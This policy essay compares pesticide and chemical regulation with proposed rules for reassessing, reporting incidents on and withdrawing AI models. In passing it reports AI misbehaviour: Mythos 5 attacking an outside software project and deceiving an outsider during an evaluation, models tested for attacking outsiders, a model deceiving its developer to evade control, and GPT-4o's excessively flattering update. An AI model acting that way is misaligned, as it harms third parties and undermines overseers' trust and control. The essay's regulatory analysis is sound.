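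It is harder to say when an old model becomes a new one. The European Commission (2025) treats everything a developer builds from one large training run as the same model, however much further training it adds. On that reading, a much-improved version released in 2026 might keep the 2027 deadline of the model it came from. Shortly before the Commission published its guidelines, the law firm Simmons & Simmons argued for a broad exemption of this kind in *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* (2025). The firm called it "farcical" to regulate a minor tweak when the original model had no duties yet. This argument is good for minor tweaks but much weaker for further training that adds a dangerous ability.

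According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies another company's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Training an open-weight model on 800,000 examples of 10,000 tokens each, for instance, would use 8 billion tokens. If the original training used 15 trillion tokens, the modification would have to be more than 600 times larger to exceed the threshold. DeepSeek's experiment with R1's answers suggests that training on this scale can change a model's abilities a great deal.

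The Act is more lenient toward older "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Most of these are exempt indefinitely unless their design changes significantly, although developers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The Omnibus moved the start of the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027 for some systems and from August 2027 to August 2028 for others, which also gave companies more time to qualify for the exemption. It clarified that one sale before the rules start is enough to exempt later copies of the same design. For example, a company that lawfully sells one copy of a hiring system in November 2027 can sell thousands more in 2029 without meeting the new requirements.

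### Choosing a rule for older models

A permanent exemption is easiest to defend for a closed model that is well below the frontier and will soon be retired. The exemption should end if the developer adds powerful tools or trains the model further, much as a design change ends the exemption for high-risk systems in Europe. The main danger is that developers will rush to release models before the law takes effect. If it takes effect in one month, a developer whose model needs two more months of testing has a strong reason to release it early.

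Phased deadlines remove most of that incentive, because an early release only postpones the tests. They would also be much easier to set for AI than they were for chemicals. ECHA handled more than 20,000 substances, whereas an AI regulator might find only a few dozen older models capable enough to need testing. If there were 50, and a basic set of automated tests cost $200,000 per model, the total would be $10 million. The regulator could follow the example of the first REACH deadline and start with models that are widely used or have known dangerous abilities. Tests might be due within three months for the most capable closed models and within a year for the rest, and a developer that missed its deadline would have to stop offering the model.

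A third possibility is to retest older models whenever a regulator adopts a new threshold or a much better test. Retesting could reveal abilities that nobody could bring out when the model was released. It would be expensive for trials with people but fairly cheap for automated tests, which a laboratory can run as easily on an old model as on a new one. The developer of a closed model could choose between having it retested and retiring it.

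Deadlines and new tests come too late to prevent the release of open-weight models, so the most important rule is to test these models before anyone can download them. Later tests are still useful because software companies and hospitals can use the results to learn what to prepare for. A government can also run these tests without the developer's help. AISI measured the abilities of GLM-5.2 this way, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published its own assessment of GLM-5.3 in September 2026. EPA has never had that advantage with an old chemical, because even with a sample of the substance, someone must still pay for a two-year study in rats.

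## Reviewing approvals as evidence accumulates

Farmers may go on spraying a pesticide for decades after it passes the tests available at the time of approval. American law provides three ways to reopen that approval. EPA must review every pesticide on a 15-year cycle, the company must report new evidence of harm, and EPA can demand further studies when it needs them. The European Union has similar tools, but its institutions are now arguing over whether to abandon most scheduled reviews. The same choice is more pressing for AI regulators, because frontier models change far too quickly for a 15-year cycle.

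### Three ways to reopen an approval

The American schedule comes from a 2007 amendment to FIFRA, which requires EPA to review each pesticide at least once every 15 years and decide whether it still meets the standard for registration. In this process, called registration review, EPA staff draft a new risk assessment, take public comments, propose a decision and then issue it. They can require a lower application rate or protective clothing, or cancel some or all of the pesticide's uses. If EPA has finished its work on human health but not on endangered species, it can issue an interim decision that changes the label and leaves the remaining work for later.

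Between reviews, section 6(a)(2) of FIFRA requires a company with a registered pesticide to send EPA any new factual information about unreasonable adverse effects, and EPA's regulations list what counts. If a new study finds tumors at a lower dose than earlier studies did, the company generally has 30 days to tell EPA. It must also report complaints, such as a dog owner's claim that a flea collar caused a seizure, even if the owner hasn't proved the connection. The company has 15 days to report an alleged human death. It reports other serious cases in monthly batches and minor ones as quarterly counts.

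For industrial chemicals, section 8(e) of TSCA is much vaguer. A company must inform EPA immediately if it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a chemical presents a substantial risk. EPA generally allows 30 days for this.

EPA can also send a data call-in, which demands studies from every company with a registration for the ingredient. Each company has 90 days to show that it is taking steps to produce the data. EPA can suspend a company's registration by showing that it did not comply, without having to show that the pesticide is harmful.

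### What DuPont did not report

A reporting duty relies on the company to recognize bad news and hand it over. DuPont found enlarged livers in rat studies around 1961, before TSCA existed, but its later findings on PFOA, a PFAS chemical it used to make Teflon in West Virginia, came after the law was passed.

In 1981 the manufacturer 3M told DuPont that PFOA had caused eye defects in unborn rats. DuPont moved women out of jobs that exposed them to the chemical and tested the blood of some who had been pregnant. It found PFOA in at least one baby, which meant the chemical could cross the placenta. Two of seven babies had eye or facial defects. Seven births are too few to show that PFOA was the cause, but section 8(e) does not require proof. DuPont also learned that the chemical had reached public drinking water near the plant. It did not report either finding to EPA at the time.

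EPA learned of the evidence largely because of a lawsuit. Robert Bilott, a lawyer for a farmer whose cattle were dying near a DuPont landfill, sent EPA a large collection of documents in 2001, many of which he had obtained from the company through the lawsuit. EPA brought its own case in 2004. DuPont argued that it had no duty to report, but settled in 2005 without admitting liability. It paid a penalty of $10.25 million and agreed to spend another $6.25 million on environmental projects. Spread over the 20 years between the blood tests and Bilott's sending the documents, the penalty comes to about $500,000 a year.

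The delay also postponed the research that could have answered the question. A separate settlement with residents paid for a panel of scientists to study about 69,000 people who had drunk the water. By 2012 the panel had found probable links between PFOA and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer.

Other companies besides DuPont also had unreported evidence. In the 1990s EPA offered reduced, capped penalties to companies that searched their files for information they should have submitted under section 8(e). About 120 companies took part and handed over more than 10,000 studies and reports. Companies have also failed to report evidence under the more detailed pesticide rules. In 1995 the pesticide maker DowElanco paid nearly $900,000, or roughly $3,500 a claim, for not forwarding to EPA about 250 claims that its chlorpyrifos products had harmed people.

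A vague reporting duty lets the company that holds the evidence decide what it means. A list of reportable events leaves the company less discretion, but someone outside the company still has to be able to inspect its files. EPA had no routine way to do that in DuPont's case, and the evidence came out because a farmer could sue. A law that bars lawsuits over approved products would block some of the suits that could reveal such evidence.

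### Cancellation and leftover stock

If EPA decides that a pesticide no longer meets the standard, it notifies the company that it intends to cancel the registration. The company has 30 days to fix the problem or ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge. The hearing can take years, and the pesticide usually stays on sale meanwhile unless EPA suspends it. In an emergency, EPA can suspend it before any hearing. Many companies cancel voluntarily instead.

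The weedkiller DCPA, which farmers used on crops such as broccoli and onions, shows how long the process can take. In 2013 EPA demanded more than 20 studies from AMVAC, the sole manufacturer of DCPA. One of them, a test of thyroid development in fetuses, was due in January 2016, but AMVAC didn't submit it until August 2022, a few months after EPA threatened to suspend the registration. The results led EPA to estimate that some pregnant workers could receive 4 to 20 times the dose it considered safe for their babies. The label let workers back into a treated field after 12 hours, but EPA found that some fields could remain unsafe for 25 days or more.

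EPA issued an emergency suspension in August 2024, its first in almost 40 years, and canceled the product that autumn. More than 11 years had passed since it first demanded the data. For much of that time, EPA had the power to suspend DCPA over the missing data, but it did not threaten to do so until 2022.

After a cancellation, EPA has to decide what to do with the product already in warehouses and barns. If EPA has no serious safety concern, it often gives the manufacturer a year to sell its stock and lets shops and farmers use up theirs. For DCPA, it stopped sale and use at once. Letting farmers use up the stock avoids waste and improper dumping, but it prolongs the exposure that led to the cancellation. Until 1988, the government generally had to compensate manufacturers for suspended and canceled stock, so EPA had a financial reason to hesitate before suspending or canceling a product.

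### Fifteen years of registration review

The 2007 amendment gave EPA until October 1, 2022 to review the 726 groups of related products, or cases, that it had registered before October 2007. EPA's *Pesticide Registration Review Deadline* (2022) gives the position five days before that date:

| Stage | Cases | Share of 726 |
|---|---|---|
| Draft risk assessment | 685 | 94% |
| Interim decision | 431 | about 60% |
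| Final decision | 151 | 21% |
| Neither interim nor final decision | 144 | 20% |

EPA blamed the pandemic, which had greatly increased its work on disinfectants, as well as late data from companies, lawsuits and difficult science. The largest obstacle to final decisions was probably the requirement to assess each pesticide's effects on endangered species, which often involves consulting two wildlife agencies. Together with the review under FIFRA, this process takes at least four years for each ingredient and sometimes more than 12. EPA also had to deal with the hormone screening that had stalled for years.

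Missing the deadline did not affect sales, because a pesticide without a finished review can stay on the market under its existing label. Congress then moved the deadline to October 1, 2026. By April 2023, 63 newer cases had also come due within the extended period, and EPA (2023) had issued final decisions for 20 percent of the combined 789. To finish the original 726 on time, EPA would have needed about 144 final decisions a year from October 2022, up from an average of ten. Most cases already had an interim decision, so the comparison exaggerates the remaining work, but the required rate was still far higher than any EPA had achieved.

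EPA was issuing final decisions right up to the new deadline. Aidala (2026), in *EPA Announces the Availability of the Final 4-CPA Registration Review Decision*, describes one from September 28 on 4-CPA, a chemical that stops mung beans from growing long roots as they sprout. EPA found no risks from it. A proposed farm bill would move the deadline again, to 2031, giving EPA 24 years for a round of reviews that the law meant to take 15.

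The reviews have nevertheless led to many changes. EPA (2021) counted 120 cases in which it had canceled some or all uses, and by September 2022 there were 140, about one in four of the cases with an interim or final decision. Nearly 70 percent of the decisions on conventional pesticides, which are mostly synthetic, added new measures to protect people or wildlife. Where EPA acted to protect human health, it almost always required more protective equipment or engineering controls, and it lowered application rates in 60 percent of those cases.

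These figures show that when EPA reopened an old approval, it usually found something to change. If it had waited for a specific warning about each product, it would probably have left many of those labels unchanged. The figures count restrictions and don't measure how many illnesses were prevented, and some of the canceled uses may have mattered little.

### Europe's dispute over renewal

In Europe, the first approval of an active ingredient generally lasts up to ten years and later ones up to 15. The company has to apply for renewal about three years before the approval expires. In principle this is much stricter than the American schedule, because the approval lapses unless it is renewed.

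European officials also finish reviews late, and the Commission extends an approval when the delay is not the company's fault. The approval of the fungicide boscalid was due to end in 2018, but the Commission extended it repeatedly. In February 2025 the EU's General Court ruled that such extensions cannot be automatic and that the Commission must check whether the company contributed to the delay.

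In December 2025 the Commission proposed ending most of these renewals as part of Omnibus X, a package that amends ten food and feed laws. Authorities would reassess most active ingredients only when concerns arose, according to Giufrè (2026) in *Food and feed omnibus*, written for the campaign group The Good Lobby. Agence Europe's *NGOs raise alarm over 49 pesticides facing unlimited approval* reports that one campaign group counted 49 synthetic pesticides that would immediately gain unlimited approval if the proposal took effect on January 1, 2027.

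The Commission argues mainly that the system is overloaded. Officials who spend years renewing ingredients that cause little concern have less time for dangerous ones and for new, safer products. In April, EFSA's executive director, Nikolaus Kriz, told a European Parliament committee that he supported the proposal's objectives (Agence Europe, *EFSA Executive Director supports more targeted, risk-based approach to pesticides*).

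But in written answers to two politicians in May, EFSA estimated that about 50 more experts, together with a policy of rejecting inadequate dossiers, could clear the backlog of renewals in three years. Changeur's *EFSA proposes alternative to unlimited pesticide authorisations in EU* reports that the Commission's plan would take eight. An EFSA official had told the French parliament in 2023 that 50 experts and €15 million would be enough, according to a letter published by the campaign group PAN Europe. If these estimates are roughly right, the overload justifies hiring more people and rejecting poor dossiers rather than giving up renewals.

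In September, 573 researchers, doctors and officials asked Parliament to pause the package until someone had independently assessed its effects. Økologisk Nu's *573 researchers and experts warn* (2026) reports their complaint that most experts at a parliamentary hearing had ties to agriculture, and that Parliament's environment committee had rejected an impact assessment by its own research service. Ecotox Blog's *European Commission proposes indefinite approval of pesticide active substances* objects to the plan itself, arguing that regular renewal is a core part of protection because many harms, especially long-term ones, emerge slowly.

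The package would also change what happens after a ban. Companies would normally have six months to sell their stock and users another 12 to finish it, but the total could rise to three years if farmers had "no other reasonable means" of protecting their crops. The proposals now differ considerably:

| Position | How long an approval lasts | Maximum time to use up banned products |
|---|---|---|
| Current law | Generally up to 10 years, then up to 15 | 18 months |
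| Commission, December 2025 | Most without an end date | 18 months, or three years without a reasonable alternative |
| Parliament's lead negotiators, July 2026 | Most without an end date, with reassessment optional and harder to trigger | Three years by default |
| Council of member states, September 2026 | Up to 15 years, then up to 25; no end date for low-risk substances | Up to three years |

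The Brussels Times' *EU moves to tighten pesticide rules while easing burden on producers* (2026) reported that the Council hoped for a deal with Parliament by the end of 2026. In October, Fox (2026), in *MEPs pause a vote on an EU pesticides bill*, found that Parliament had yet to set a date for its vote. In late November, Sandin (2026), in *Bekämpningsmedel på obestämd tid*, reported that members were struggling to agree on a compromise, and Boursorama's *Pesticides : le vote sur les autorisations illimitées repoussé à 2027* (2026) reported that the vote would not take place until 2027, so there will be no deal by the end of 2026. By the time of these reports, 52 scientific and medical societies from 16 countries had already warned of risks to health.

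### Dates and triggers together

Europe's experience supports both scheduled and unscheduled reviews. In 2013 the Commission restricted three neonicotinoids, including clothianidin, after new research on bees led it to ask EFSA for an unscheduled assessment. The approvals still had years to run, so waiting for renewal would have delayed the restrictions considerably. Chlorpyrifos lost its European approval in January 2020, when it came up for renewal and EFSA raised concerns about damage to DNA and to children's developing brains.

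Targeted reassessment can respond soon after evidence of harm emerges, while periodic renewal limits the delay in cases that reassessment misses. Suppose strong evidence of harm is equally likely to emerge at any time between two renewals, and targeted reassessment catches 80 percent of cases about two years after it does. Products in the other 20 percent stay on sale until the next renewal. With renewals every 15 years, the missed cases wait 7.5 years on average, and the average for all cases is about three years. With renewals every 25 years, as the Council proposes, the overall average rises to about four years. Without renewals, the missed products might stay on sale indefinitely.

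The Council's longer cycle therefore adds relatively little delay if targeted reassessment works well. If reassessment catches only 30 percent of cases, the average wait rises from about six years to more than nine. The Council has tried to increase that share by asking EFSA to track published research and monitoring data, which seems a sensible condition for any longer cycle.

The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an EU advisory body, objects in its opinion to letting only the Commission and member states decide when to reassess an approval. It wants EFSA to be able to call for a reassessment itself. The Commission's proposal may also reduce the warnings that prompt reassessments. Thin (2026), in *X Marks The Spot*, reports a complaint from PAN Europe's director that countries could no longer rely on the latest independent research when they authorize products.

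The right to petition a regulator to review an approval is of little use unless the regulator must answer by a deadline. Two campaign groups petitioned EPA in 2007 to end the use of chlorpyrifos on food. EPA refused in 2017, then banned the use in 2021 under a court order, and another court overturned that ban in 2023.

### How quickly an AI approval goes out of date

METR measures an AI model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that time horizons on its largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months.

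At that rate, the time horizon of the best models grows tenfold in a year. In four years, the length of EPA's first extension, it would grow about 10,000-fold. The trend is unlikely to continue that long, but even a one-year review cycle would leave a regulator well behind the models.

However, the trend is across successive models. A model with fixed parameters does not double its own abilities every few months, just as a weedkiller does not become more toxic when chemists invent a stronger one. The doubling time matters most for two other things a regulator might approve.

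A developer can change the model behind a service without changing the service's name. If a regulator approved a company's chatbot in January and the company replaced the model in April and again in August, the approval would describe a model that was no longer in use.

The tests themselves can also become outdated. Suppose the longest task in a standard set takes a skilled person 16 hours, and the best model has a time horizon of four hours. After two doublings, or about seven months, the best model would have a time horizon of 16 hours and complete half of the tasks that long, so the set could no longer show much about the model's limits. A regulator might therefore have to review its required tests twice a year, even if it rarely reviewed an unchanged model.

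Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models generally have to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, though they can skip an update if the model has not changed. This exemption is reasonable only if events other than a change to the model can reopen the assessment, because an unchanged model can still become more dangerous.

### Events that should reopen an assessment

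The Code lists several such events, including further training, new tools, a serious incident and better methods of evaluation. A regulator could attach a specific set of tests and a deadline to each:

| Event | Tests to repeat | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| New tool, or larger teams of agents | Long tasks, using the new set-up | Before customers get access |
| Further training | Automated tests of ability and behavior | Before release of the new version |
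| Serious incident or near miss | A simulation of the incident, with variations | Begin within days |
| Better elicitation method | Tests of dangerous abilities, using the method | Within 30 days |

The developer controls the first two events and can run the tests in advance. But it may change a model dozens of times a year, and fully reviewing each change would be impractical. The developer could run the automated tests every time and move to tests with people only if a score rose by more than a set margin over the last fully reviewed version.

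Incidents are harder to plan for. After the accident at AISI in July, researchers built simulations to measure how often Mythos 5 and other models would attack an outsider. This is close to an ideal targeted reassessment, because the researchers used a real failure to design a better test and then ran it on rival models too. A regulator could require every developer with a similar model to run the same test, much as a data call-in goes to every company that sells an ingredient.

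Better elicitation is the event a developer is most likely to overlook, because the model has not changed and no one has complained. If an academic publishes a better prompting method, a model that scored just below a trigger before release may now score above it, but the developer has little reason to find out. A rule that let the developer decide whether a new method was important enough to justify a retest would have the weakness that DuPont exploited in section 8(e). A government institute could instead keep a public list of methods that require a retest.

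Relying on triggers alone would leave the same gap as in Europe, because some problems never set off a trigger. A regulator could add a short scheduled review, perhaps every six months while a model remains on sale. To avoid a backlog like EPA's, it could let the approval lapse if the developer missed the deadline for submitting new test results, but not if officials were late in reviewing them. A six-month deadline would be unreasonable for a two-year rat study, but many automated tests take hours or days.

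### Incident reports for pesticides and AI

AI laws set reporting deadlines as short as those for pesticides, or shorter, but they cover far fewer events. California's SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve death, injury or a catastrophe that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to evade control, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

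Mythos 5's attack on a real software project would probably not have qualified for reporting, because it injured nobody, it happened during an evaluation, and the model deceived an outsider rather than its developer. The pesticide rules, by contrast, may require a company to report a single sick dog. A regulator that receives reports of only the worst incidents cannot notice a pattern of smaller ones beforehand.

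The pesticide rules also cover bad test results, which are often the earliest warning. An insecticide maker that discovers a new effect in rats has to report the study even if no person has fallen ill. California's incident rules generally impose no similar duty on an AI developer that retests a released model and finds a much higher score on a biological weapons test. The developer does have to send the state periodic summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use. The EU's Code comes closer to the pesticide rules, because it requires an updated report when a finding undermines the developer's earlier assessment.

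However, wider reporting duties can produce more reports than a regulator can use. EPA received more than 100,000 reports about Seresto flea and tick collars in about a decade. When it reviewed reported pet deaths, it could not determine the cause of many because the reports lacked basic details. In 2023 it let the collar stay on sale but limited the approval to five years and required the company to collect fuller information.

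The number of complaints also means little without the number of users. A hundred reports of dangerous medical advice from a chatbot with 500 million users could reflect a lower failure rate than three reports from one with 10,000. Developers can count conversations, whereas a collar maker knows only how many collars it has sold. Developers also have transcripts, which can show exactly what the model did.

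AI regulators could copy EPA's graded reporting system. A developer would report each break-in to a real system individually within days. It would send details of less serious unauthorized actions every month and counts of minor ones every quarter, along with the amount of use. It would have 30 days to report any retest result that crossed a trigger. The regulator would still need the power to inspect logs. An amnesty for old incidents, like EPA's in the 1990s, might reveal how many incidents developers had overlooked or kept quiet about.

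EPA has posted pesticide incident data online since 2023, so outsiders can look for patterns that officials have missed. California will publish only anonymous, aggregated information about AI incidents. This protects trade secrets and security details, but a hospital could not learn from it that the model it uses had been involved in several incidents.

### Withdrawing a hosted model

A developer that runs a model on its own servers has options that a pesticide company lacks. It can withdraw the model within hours, switch off one tool, block a type of request, limit access to vetted customers or go back to an earlier version. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering, and began to reverse it three days later. Pesticide regulators can make label changes that are almost as specific, but they depend on farmers to read the new label.

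A hosted model leaves no stock in warehouses, so the usual reason for a grace period does not apply. But customers may have built software around the model. If a hospital uses it to sort urgent messages, a sudden shutdown could harm patients, and a replacement may make different mistakes. Anthropic generally gives customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. A regulator could allow a similar period for an ordinary withdrawal but none in an emergency, which is how EPA handled DCPA. It could also let particular customers keep using the model under restrictions while they test a substitute.

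People can grow attached to a model as well. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from its chatbot, and users objected so strongly that it brought the older model back for paying customers within days. It did not retire GPT-4o from the chatbot until February 2026. If an agency had ordered the withdrawal, it would have faced the same pressure.

A regulator that ordered a model withdrawn would also have to specify what the developer could still do with it. The weights would remain on the company's servers, where staff could keep using them and someone could steal them. Cloud companies may run copies under contract, and the developer may have trained newer models on the withdrawn model's answers. If the model tended to attack outsiders, the order should cover internal use and require tests of those newer models. If the problem was a weak filter on the public version,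 it might be enough to take that version offline until the developer had repaired the filter and repeated the tests.
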